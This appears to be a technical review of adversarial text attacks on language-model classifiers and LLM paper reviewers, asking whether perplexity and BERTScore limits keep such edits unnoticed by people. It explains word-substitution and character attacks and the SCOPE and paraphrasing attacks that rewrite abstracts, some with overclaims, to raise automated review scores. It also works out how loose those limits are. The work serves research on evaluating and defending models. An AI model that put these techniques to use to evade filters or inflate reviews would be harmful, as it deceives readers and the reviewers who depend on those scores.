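# Perplexity and BERTScore as limits on adversarial text: do they keep attacks from human notice?

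## What it means for an attack on a language model to go unnoticed

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered to make a language model give a wrong output, or one the attacker has chosen. Older research usually targets classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a collection of film reviews. One reviewer wrote, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labelled this review negative. An attack program then changed "film" to "films", and the classifier labelled the review positive. A person would still read the altered version as a warning against the film, and might take the extra "s" for a typing mistake.

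These attacks are meant to make a model err without a human reader noticing. Many attack papers include no test with readers and rely instead on two automatic limits. They use perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, as a proxy for fluency. They use BERTScore, which compares the words of the altered text with those of the original, as a proxy for unchanged meaning. The assumption is that a person would not notice the attack if the text passes both. Whether that is true depends partly on what "notice" means, and researchers have used the word in several different senses.

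### From images to text

Attacks that go unnoticed are usually called "imperceptible" in the literature, a term that comes from research on images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the interest in tiny changes to an early experiment on image classifiers. The experimenters slightly changed the pixel values of a picture that a classifier recognised, and the classifier labelled the new version differently. The two versions typically looked the same to a person.

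An attack can change a pixel's brightness by an amount too small to see, but it can only change text by whole characters, and two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris and colleagues point out. The exception is attacks that exploit character encoding by using invisible characters or look-alike letters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, reports that messages containing these characters looked identical on Android and iOS phones. With other attacks, anyone who compares the original and altered texts side by side can find the difference.

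Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write the attacker's problem in a general form that covers images and text alike. Let $h$ be the classifier, $x$ the original input, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered input. The attacker picks a loss $\ell$ that gets smaller as $h$ moves towards a wrong answer, and then looks for

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x', y; h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

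Here $\rho$ is a perceptibility measure that takes the two inputs and returns a non-negative number, and $\epsilon$ is the largest value the attacker will accept. This is a hard constraint, so the attack rejects any $x'$ for which $\rho(x, x')$ exceeds $\epsilon$. In the soft version, the attacker minimises $\ell(x', y; h) + \lambda\,\rho(x, x')$, which penalises perceptible changes rather than ruling them out, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

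Researchers disagree about what to use for $\rho$. For images, they commonly use a geometric distance between the two sets of pixel values. Text has no such obvious candidate. Guo and colleagues note that inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, although it counts as an edit of only one token.

Even for images, the standard measure, pixel distance, is a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues observe that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but usually a large one in pixel distance, while pictures at equal distance from an original can look dramatically different from one another. They add that noticing depends on how long observers have to decide and whether they have any motive to look for differences. Pixel distance accounts for neither, because it is calculated only from the two images.

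Researchers could ask people to judge each altered text, but they seldom do. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that human judgement is slow and expensive, so attacks use proxy measures. One search method that Morris and colleagues tested sent the classifier more than 3,000 queries per text on average, too many for any panel of readers to judge.

The proxies reflect different ideas of what should stay the same. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks meant to be imperceptible in appearance, such as small misspellings, from those meant to be imperceptible in meaning, such as synonym substitutions. Guo and colleagues aimed for imperceptibility in meaning. They used BERTScore to measure perceptibility and perplexity to keep the wording fluent, both as soft constraints.

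### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues replaced the single measure $\rho$ with a list of yes-or-no conditions on the original and the altered text. An attack succeeds if it fools the model and the altered text meets every condition that the situation requires. They sorted the conditions into four families. To illustrate each family, they altered the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 so that it broke a condition in that family.

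| Family | What the altered text must do | An alteration that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Keep the meaning of the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | Stay grammatical | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Share most of its characters with the original | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Appear unmodified to a reader | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

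Semantics constraints are mainly meant to keep the correct label unchanged, since text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label. But if a classifier has to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, an attack that changes "why" to "wherefore" may change the correct label even though it preserves the meaning. Overlap constraints, such as a maximum number of character edits, suit attackers who are willing to misspell words.

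The "gonna" line keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but it fails because Shakespeare never used the word, which was first recorded in 1806. A reader with some knowledge of the period's English will sense that somebody has tampered with the sonnet, though other readers may not. Morris and colleagues therefore treat non-suspicion as dependent on context, since a sentence that seems normal in a kindergartner's homework could look very odd in an academic paper.

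Non-suspicion is the family of constraints that concerns whether people notice an attack, and the usual metrics were not built to measure it. Attack designers can use similarity scores for semantics, grammar checkers and part-of-speech rules for grammaticality, and edit counts for overlap. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) reviewed this practice in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* and concluded that, broadly speaking, researchers had not yet turned non-suspicion into a working metric.

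In the table, BERTScore belongs under semantics. Perplexity is harder to place, but fluency is closer to grammaticality than to anything else there. A paper that offers the two scores as evidence that nobody will notice an attack therefore relies on the inference that fluent text with the same meaning won't arouse suspicion. This may hold often enough to be useful, but it needs testing, because a text can keep its meaning and grammar and still look wrong, as the sonnet shows.

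Morris and colleagues define non-suspicion by human judgment. Judges see a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and guess which is which. An altered text counts as non-suspicious if the share of judges who call it computer-altered is no higher than a threshold the researcher sets between 0 and 1.

### What a reader judges, and with what in view

Whether people notice an attack can mean several things, which Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) distinguish in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* Suspicion is the judgement that a computer has altered the text. Detectability is the share of the altered words that readers can point out. Validity is whether people still put the altered text in the same category as the original. Readers also rate, on a scale of one to four, whether the altered text preserves the meaning of the original.

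A reader can easily spot an altered word without finding it very suspicious. Tonni and colleagues print a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture", along with two attacks on it. One drops a letter to produce "gaced". Most readers could point to that word at once, but many would take it for a human typing error. The other produces "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which a typing slip would not explain.

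An attack is not valid if it changes the label a person would give the text. In an example from Morris and colleagues, an attack changed a film reviewer's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. A person might well do the same, which makes it hard to say that the classifier made a mistake. But a reader can also find a text grotesque and still give it the original label, so a good validity score is no evidence that an attack went unnoticed.

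Small differences in how a survey question is worded also matter. Morris and colleagues object to surveys that ask only whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when two sentences differ by only a few words but mean different things. They would instead ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a survey in which paid workers separately chose a label, rated similarity to the original, and judged how likely it was that a machine had replaced some words. The workers also rated the similarity of two identical texts, a sensible check on how people use the scale.

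What it means for an attack to go unnoticed also depends on what the reader can see. In the questionnaire of Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants first read texts one at a time, five altered and five original in random order, and never saw two versions of the same text at this stage. They labeled each text, commented on its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who suspected a computer then marked the words they thought it had changed. In the next task, participants learned exactly how many words the attack had altered and had to pick that many. The original appeared beside the altered text only in the last part.

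Readers who see both the original and the altered text can judge how close the two are, which is different from judging whether the altered text looks suspicious on its own. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people each original next to its altered version, with the changed words in colour, and asked them to rate the pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). For one set of film reviews, they already had suspicion ratings, also on a five-point scale, from people who saw the texts singly. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Counting scores of 1 or 2, readers rated 69.49% of the sentences unsuspicious but only 41.96% close to the original.

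So readers who see only the altered text are, on the whole, more forgiving than those who also see the original. Individual sentences can show the opposite. One attack changed "a markedly inactive film city" to "a markedly idling film city", and the altered version scored 1 for closeness to the original, the best possible score, but 4 for suspicion. One sentence is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because "idling" is a small change from "inactive" yet reads oddly to someone who hasn't seen the original.

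BERTScore is computed from both the original and the altered text, which a reader would also need to compare them, while perplexity is computed from the altered text alone, which is all that many readers see. The recipient of a fraudulent email has no original to compare it with, and neither does someone browsing hotel reviews. Most attacks that depend on fooling a person should therefore be judged by whether the text raises suspicion on a single reading. High similarity to an original that the reader will never see is at best indirect evidence about that.

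### Whether an attacker needs to go unnoticed

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that many attackers do not care whether people notice their changes. Their central case is a person who wants to get an offensive message past an automatic filter. The message has to pass the filter and still convey its offensive meaning, and neither goal requires the changes to be hard to see. Readers can still understand a message full of stray spaces and odd characters. On this view, researchers impose thresholds on sentence similarity or perplexity that real attackers ignore.

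Chen and colleagues rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and needing few queries above small edits, low perplexity and correct grammar as goals for an attacker. They also built a crude rule-based attack, modelled on what users of online platforms already do, and had people score out of 2 how well its output kept the harmful meaning. It scored 1.78 on disinformation and 1.98 on toxic comments. BERT-Attack, a much more sophisticated program that uses a language model to replace words, scored 0.45 and 0.35.

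The crude attack damaged grammar more severely than its rivals, yet its texts scored as more fluent by perplexity, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the language model was trained on so much informal writing that mangled text resembled its training data.

Gilmer and colleagues raised a similar objection earlier. They searched for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, and found no compelling case. One of their examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to escape automatic detection. The viewers can see the cropping but don't mind, because they are on the attacker's side. Morris and colleagues make the same point about text, using the example of an illegally distributed PDF. Its readers know somebody has altered it but don't care as long as the content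 is intact.

Many attacks have to get past a human reader as well as a machine. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite fake news and phishing, where a text that gets through the filter achieves very little if its reader thinks a computer wrote it. Tonni and colleagues add fake reviews, and point out that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors and clumsy writing in suspect emails. Morris and colleagues give the example of a student who disguises a plagiarised paper to get it past a plagiarism checker, but still has to hand in something grammatical.

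A third person may also stand between the attacker and the audience. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) counts stealth among the criteria for a practical attack because human examiners, as well as automatic defences, can remove a text they recognise as manipulated. This somewhat weakens the case of the offensive post, since a moderator could remove it even if its intended readers are willing to read it.

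The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2022 paper suggests. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news are more effective when they are fluent and look natural, but claim that attackers will sacrifice these qualities when they conflict with their main goals. Their critics require that the text arouse no suspicion, not that it be indistinguishable from the original, and they require this only where an unwilling person will read it.

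The limits became looser still with large language models. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), attacks on these models can usually differ from an original text by any amount, although some researchers have begun to require high text quality, using perplexity as one measure. Someone who types a hostile prompt into a chatbot has no other reader to fool, so the objection of Chen and colleagues applies in full. Whether the words look odd matters again if the attacker hides them in a document that a colleague or customer will also read.

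## How perplexity and BERTScore are computed and used as limits

Perplexity and BERTScore each reduce a text to a single number by averaging over its tokens, the words and word pieces a language model reads. A single strange word therefore changes the score less in a longer text.

### Perplexity

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works through a text from left to right and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. For a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the first step is to add up their negative logarithms:

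$$\mathrm{NLL}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}).$$

This total is the negative log-likelihood, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(x)}{N}\right).$$

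Suppose each word of "We enjoyed the whole film" is one token, and a model gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.001, so the total negative log-likelihood is 6.91 nats, or 1.38 per token on average. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, 3.98. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4.

If an attack changes "film" to "celluloid", to which the model assigns a hundredth of the probability at that point, the total rises by 4.61 nats, the logarithm of 100, and the perplexity goes from 3.98 to 10. The same swap at the end of a hundred-token text with the same starting perplexity would be just as odd and would also add 4.61 nats, but the perplexity would only rise to 4.17.

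Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. A model trained on newspapers will assign slang a lower probability than a model trained on internet forums will. Models also differ in how they split words into tokens. If another model gave the example sentence the same total of 6.91 nats but split it into seven tokens, the perplexity would be 2.68 instead of 3.98. A limit chosen for one model therefore doesn't carry over to another.

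GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so researchers must choose how to split longer texts. If they cut a text into separate blocks, the first tokens of each block have little context before them and usually get lower probabilities, which raises the perplexity. A sliding window avoids most of this by overlapping the blocks and scoring only the tokens that have enough text before them.

A program can also compute the perplexity of each short window of text and keep the highest value, as some defenders do when filtering prompts. A burst of strange wording is then harder to hide, because it is averaged with far less ordinary text than in a single score for the whole text.

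### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to grade machine translations and image captions against reference sentences. Older measures such as BLEU count the word sequences that two sentences share, so they undervalue paraphrases. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

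BERTScore instead compares contextual embeddings, which are vectors that a model such as BERT computes for each token from the token itself and the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In an attack, the original text $x$ serves as the reference and the altered text $x'$ takes the place of the translation. Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}'_j$ be their token vectors, scaled to length 1 so that the product of two vectors is their cosine, and let $|x|$ be the number of tokens in $x$. Then

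$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}'_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|x'|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}'_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall, $R$, is the average similarity between each token of the original and its closest match in the altered text. Precision, $P$, is the same average with the two texts swapped. F1 combines the two.

As an example, take "the film dragged" as the original and "the movie really dragged" as the altered version, with these invented similarities:

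| | the | movie | really | dragged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **film** | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| **dragged** | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Recall is 0.95, the mean of the highest values in the three rows (0.98, 0.92 and 0.95). Precision is 0.88, the mean of the highest values in the four columns (0.98, 0.92, 0.66 and 0.95). F1 is 0.91. "The" scores below 1 against itself because its vector reflects the new words around it. The added word "really" lowers precision but does not directly affect recall, because it is not the best match for any token in the original.

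The choice among the three scores usually makes little difference, but there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of translation systems. For six of the seven languages translated into English, all three scores had correlations of at least 0.98 with the ratings. For Turkish, with only five systems to compare, the correlation was 0.791 for precision and 0.054 for recall.

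Researchers can also give rare words more weight than common ones. The usual weight is inverse document frequency, or idf, which for a token $w$ is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain $w$. Suppose "the" occurs in 90% of the sentences, "film" in 30% and "dragged" in 1%. Their weights are 0.11, 1.20 and 4.61. If an attack changed "dragged" to "hauled" and the best match for "dragged" fell to 0.70, plain recall would be 0.87 and weighted recall 0.75. Weighting therefore makes the score more sensitive to changes in the words that carry most of the content. The software package leaves the weights off by default because the improvement was inconsistent, according to its PyPI page, *BERTScore*.

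Users of BERTScore also choose an embedding model. According to PyPI, the package uses RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, by default for English and offers SciBERT for scientific English. The page for a later version, *bert-score 0.3.13*, recommends DeBERTa over the default. The vectors can come from any of a model's many layers. For most models, the package uses a layer chosen by testing on a translation dataset, so the measure is tuned for grading translations, not for catching tampered text. In *Layer or Representation Space*, Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022) found that the choice of model and layer changes how BERTScore behaves on noisy text, which matters for attacks that misspell words.

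With most of these models, the package also cuts off everything after the first 510 tokens, so an attack could completely rewrite any text past that point without changing the score. The package's developers ask researchers to report a short code that records the model, layer, weighting and version, because the name "BERTScore" alone doesn't specify how a score was computed.

### Raw and rescaled scores

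A cosine can lie anywhere between -1 and 1, but BERTScore values occupy a much narrower range. Zhang, Kishore and Wu write in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note for users of the package, that scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that two texts are 85% the same.

To make the scores easier to read, they measured what BERTScore gives to sentences that have nothing to do with each other. They paired sentences at random from a large collection of web text and averaged the scores of at least half a million pairs. This average is the baseline $b$, and it differs from one embedding model to another. The rescaled score is

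$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b},$$

so that 0 stands for the average unrelated pair and 1 for a perfect match.

The baseline for RoBERTa-large can be calculated from an example on the PyPI page, where the same set of sentences has a raw F1 of 0.9593 and a rescaled F1 of 0.7590. Solving the equation for $b$ gives 0.831. In the rescaling note's example, the average for a set of German-to-English translations falls from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a slightly higher baseline of 0.838. Both results mean that two random sentences from the web score about 0.83 on average.

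Rescaling shifts and stretches all scores equally, so it doesn't affect how BERTScore ranks translation systems or how well it correlates with human ratings, as Zhang and colleagues stress. It can, however, change whether a text passes a fixed limit. A text with a raw score of 0.90 passes a limit of 0.85, but its rescaled score of 0.41 fails.

### How the two measures became a pair

Guo and colleagues built both measures into a single attack in 2021. Earlier word-substitution attacks had often chosen replacements by comparing embeddings that ignore context, which tends to produce words that don't fit the sentence. Guo and colleagues wanted penalties that took account of context, and needed them to respond smoothly to small numerical changes so that their program could work out how to improve a text. Perplexity and BERTScore met both conditions.

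Leaving aside the machinery that makes it computable, the quantity they minimised was

$$\ell(x', y; h) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(x') + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,\bigl(1 - R(x, x')\bigr).$$

The first term is the attacker's loss. The second penalises unpredictable wording, and the third penalises a fall in idf-weighted BERTScore recall.

The second term, which Guo and colleagues describe as a perplexity constraint, is the total negative log-likelihood, without the division by $N$. An odd word that adds 4.61 nats therefore adds the same penalty in a text of 20 tokens as in one of 200. The BERTScore term, however, is an average, so changing one word adds a smaller penalty in a longer text.

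The weights set how much each penalty counts relative to the other. Guo and colleagues fixed $\lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}$ at 1 and chose $\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}$ between 20 and 200 by testing on separate data. With a $\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}$ of 20, making one word a hundred times less likely adds the same penalty as lowering BERTScore by 0.23. With a $\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}$ of 200, it adds the same penalty as lowering BERTScore by 0.023. They found that a higher similarity weight made the changes less aggressive, but the attack then needed more queries to do the same damage.

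Because these are soft constraints, a very odd word can survive if it helps enough to fool the classifier. Guo and colleagues mention that one could discard unnatural texts at the end, but they checked only that the classifier gave the wrong label. Their BERTScore is also nonstandard because it uses embeddings from the same left-to-right language model that scored fluency, so its values can't be compared with the RoBERTa-large baseline.

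They judged the results by printing examples and by measuring sentence-embedding similarity, the cosine between two vectors that each represent a whole text. Their preprint reports no test with human readers. On AG News, a collection of news articles, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, with an average similarity of 0.82. When they prepared the attack on GPT-2 and then used it against BERT, the similarity on AG News was 0.69.

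The printed examples are less reassuring than the scores. Without the fluency penalty, the attack produced fragments such as "accessrage negotiations". With it, a report that the European Commission would approve accession talks with Turkey became one in which "the eurozone Union" approves talks with Barcelona. The penalty clearly helped, since every word is now real and the sentence is grammatical. But anyone who follows the news would notice something wrong, especially as the headline still mentions Turkey.

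Another example comes from a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official criteria where these are available. The attack changed the second from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The edit removed the word that made the sentence a denial, so a person might well change their answer too, although Guo and colleagues present the change as keeping most of the meaning.

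Soft constraints are still in use. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combine four measures in one weighted sum: sentence-embedding similarity, the share of changed words, new grammatical errors and GPT-2 perplexity. A good score on one measure can therefore make up for a bad score on another. They express perplexity relative to a crude first attack on the same text, so a value of 0.5 means that the current version increases perplexity half as much as that attack did. They say that adversarial texts must be imperceptible to humans and describe these measures as crucial to meeting that requirement. They had a language model assess the quality of the results.

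### Hard limits in attacks on automated reviewers

Hard constraints do not allow such trades. A recent example is *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether rewriting only a paper's abstract could raise the score the paper gets from a language model reviewer. Their program, SCOPE, has a language model rewrite the abstract in one or more of six ways, such as using more technical vocabulary, adding detail or stressing how hard the work was.

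Each rewritten abstract's perplexity under GPT-2 may be at most 1.2 times that of the original, and its BERTScore against the original must be at least 0.85. SCOPE discards any version that fails either limit and generates another. Chen, Zeng and colleagues adopted the limits so that the changes would be "realistic and difficult to detect".

The attack succeeded against all three automated reviewers in a test on 93 papers. It generated up to ten rewritten abstracts per paper and kept the best result for each. The share of papers whose score rose exceeded the share whose score fell by 46 to 58 percentage points, depending on the reviewer.

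Kaneko (2026) used the same two limits in an earlier attack on automated reviewers, *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. He chose them using 64 papers set aside for the purpose, after trying similarity limits of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and perplexity ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. He did not base them on any measurement of what readers notice, though he had three doctoral students rate the finished paraphrases for meaning and naturalness. He also concedes that BERTScore may not fully capture whether two abstracts make the same academic claims.

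Kaneko's paper uses the perplexity limit of 1.2 in two different ways. The main text defines it as a ratio to the original's perplexity, but the pseudocode compares it directly with the perplexity from the attacking model. An absolute perplexity of 1.2 would require an average probability of about 0.83 per token, which is a far stricter limit.

### What a perplexity ratio of 1.2 permits

If the altered text has as many tokens as the original, the perplexity limit is equivalent to

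$$\mathrm{NLL}(x') - \mathrm{NLL}(x) \le N \ln 1.2 \approx 0.182\,N.$$

The allowance grows in proportion to length. A sentence of 20 tokens may gain 3.6 nats in total, which isn't enough for even one word that is a hundred times less likely than the word it replaces. An abstract of 200 tokens may gain 36 nats, which is enough for seven such words, or for five that are each more than a thousand times less likely.

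The limit does not require the attack to spread these words out. If the whole rise fell within ten consecutive tokens of a 200-token abstract, the perplexity of those ten tokens would be 38 times its original value, while that of the whole abstract would be only 1.2 times as high. People read phrase by phrase, so a reader would probably notice the ten tokens even though the other 190 were normal.

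The attack can enlarge the allowance by replacing rare technical terms with everyday words or by adding predictable padding. Suppose an abstract of 200 tokens has a perplexity of 30, and an attack adds 50 tokens of stock phrasing at an average of 2 nats each. The original 200 tokens could then gain about 116 nats in total instead of 36, and the abstract would still pass. This matters for SCOPE because one of its six rewriting methods lengthens the abstract.

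These figures describe what the limit would allow, not what SCOPE produced. A modern language model rarely uses bizarre words when it rewrites an abstract, so most of its versions would probably be fluent even without the limit. The same limit would do much less to ensure fluency if an attack replaced words one at a time, without regard for how the result reads.

### What a BERTScore of 0.85 permits

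Chen, Zeng and colleagues do not state which embedding model they used, whether they rescaled the scores, or whether the limit applies to precision, recall or F1. The choice of scale alone greatly changes how strict the limit is. With RoBERTa-large and a baseline of 0.831, a raw score of 0.85 corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.11, about a tenth of the way from unrelated sentences to a perfect match, while a rescaled score of 0.85 corresponds to a raw score of 0.975.

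A simple model shows what each reading would allow. Suppose that every token the attack keeps still has a perfect match, and that every token it replaces matches only as well as tokens in unrelated sentences do on average. Each replacement then lowers raw similarity by 0.169 divided by the number of tokens in the text.

| Length | Rise in negative log-likelihood allowed by the 1.2 ratio | Tokens replaceable if 0.85 is raw | Tokens replaceable if 0.85 is rescaled |
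|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3.6 nats | 17 | 3 |
| 200 tokens | 36 nats | 177 | 30 |

In practice the numbers would be lower, because replacing a word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours, but they would be higher if the replacements were real synonyms. If the limit applies to raw scores, it excludes almost nothing. Two abstracts about different projects in the same field might well pass, since they would share more vocabulary than two random sentences from the web. If it applies to rescaled scores, it is a real restriction, although 30 replaced tokens in an abstract are still plenty for a reader to notice.

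The 0.85 limit is probably a raw score. The package returns raw scores unless the user asks for rescaling, and abstracts that SCOPE has lengthened or rewritten in more elaborate language would seldom reach 0.975, the raw equivalent of a rescaled 0.85. A different embedding model would change the baseline, so the same 0.85 could be lax or strict.

Even when a text must pass both limits, an important change can get through, because both scores are averages over the whole text. Changing "no" to "varying", as in the example from 2021, replaces a common word with one that is only moderately surprising. In a long text, this would hardly affect either score, even if it changed the most important sentence.

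One of SCOPE's six ways of rewriting, which Chen, Zeng and colleagues call overclaiming, has a similar problem. They define it as adding confident claims "that exceed the actual scope of the work", yet they class all six as preserving the meaning. Adding such claims to an abstract changes it in a way that matters to a reviewer, but a BERTScore limit near the baseline has almost no chance of detecting the change.

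### Whether people checked the SCOPE abstracts

Chen, Zeng and colleagues ran a test with 22 readers who had master's or doctoral degrees, and kept the answers of 21. Each participant read six pairs of abstracts, one for each way of rewriting. The order of the original and altered versions varied, and participants weren't told which was which. Two more pairs checked whether participants were paying attention. In one, the texts were identical, and in the other, the researchers had reversed a reported result.

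Across the six pairs, participants judged that both versions conveyed essentially the same research content in 88.9% of answers (81.0% to 100% for individual pairs). They also rated the rewritten abstracts at least as suitable for a formal paper as the originals. These results support the claim that, at least in these six examples, the rewritten abstracts were acceptable academic prose with broadly the same content.

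The participants also had to say which abstract in each pair looked revised. This was the only question that directly tested whether they noticed the attack, and guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Chen, Zeng and colleagues conclude that readers found the changes "hard to recognize", but they do not report how often participants chose correctly.

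## Controlled tests of the metrics on small edits

A simple way to test a metric is to change one thing in a text and see how far the score moves. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 perplexity and three versions of a four-word review:

| Sentence | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
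| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the verdict but multiplies the perplexity by only 1.7, while doubling the "d" in "good" multiplies it by 7.6 without changing the verdict. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore warn against using perplexity to assess whether people would notice an attack.

The comparison is a little unfair as a test of perplexity, because "This film is bad" is a normal sentence, and nobody who saw only that version would suspect a computer of altering it. BERTScore, or whatever similarity measure the attacker uses alongside perplexity, is meant to exclude the reversal. The result for "goodd" is stronger evidence against perplexity, because a reader would see the extra letter but would probably take it for a typing slip.

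The effect of each edit on perplexity also depends on the length of the text. If GPT-2 splits "This film is good" into four tokens and "goodd" into two, and the average covers every token, the total negative log-likelihood is 19.7 nats for the original, 21.9 for "bad" and 34.8 for "goodd". The reversal therefore adds 2.2 nats and the typo 15.1. In a text of 200 tokens with a perplexity of 30, the same typo would raise the perplexity only to 31.8, and the same reversal to 30.3.

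The attacks on automated reviewers limit perplexity to 1.2 times the original's. Both edits exceed that limit in the four-word review but not in the 200-token text, which could contain up to three such typos or sixteen such reversals and stay within it.

A limit can fail by passing an edit that damages the text or by rejecting one that a reader would tolerate. Most published tests cover the first kind of error.

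### Harmful edits that pass: words in the wrong sense

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked whether word-substitution attacks replace words with synonyms, as they are meant to. They examined 4,140 texts from AG News that an attack called PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that lists the senses of each English word and the synonyms for each sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion of something, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms for another sense, pushing for something, but neither fits this sentence. PWWS picks from the synonyms for all senses without checking which sense the sentence uses.

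Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word and then sorted the 26,600 replacements. Only 20.2% were synonyms in that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. In one news item, for example, a scientist who had analysed a Ukrainian politician's blood became one "who analyzed his lineage". Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, and most of these broke the grammar.

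Programs that identify word senses make mistakes, so the true share of right-sense synonyms could be higher or lower than a fifth. In an appendix that sorts the same words with an extra category for unrelated replacements, the share is 16.2%. The printed examples are the first and last successful attacks in a dataset that other researchers built, so Chiang and Lee did not hand-pick them.

Other attacks find candidates by looking for nearby word vectors or by asking BERT to fill a gap in the sentence. Chiang and Lee collected the top 30 candidates from each method for the words that another attack, TextFooler, had changed:

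| Average number among 30 candidates | Nearby word vectors | BERT fills a gap | BERT sees the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The last row is weaker evidence against the candidates than it seems, because a word can be an acceptable substitute without WordNet listing it as a synonym, and nobody asked people to judge these candidates. But the lists for "private", in a headline about a private space team, included "soldier", "camera" and "baltimore", so an attack that chooses from such lists needs a good filter.

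The usual filter is sentence-embedding similarity. To test it, Chiang and Lee took news texts that TextFooler had attacked and replaced between one and ten of the words it had changed. Each version used one type of replacement: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the same word, or random words. They then measured similarity with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder over a 15-word window around the latest replacement.

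Similarity fell as the number of replacements grew, but it fell almost equally for right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms and antonyms. Even with random common words, average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. BERT-Attack never sets its threshold higher than 0.7, so on average it would accept random words. TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 is stricter, but the ranges of scores for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Comparing whole texts instead of windows raised the scores further.

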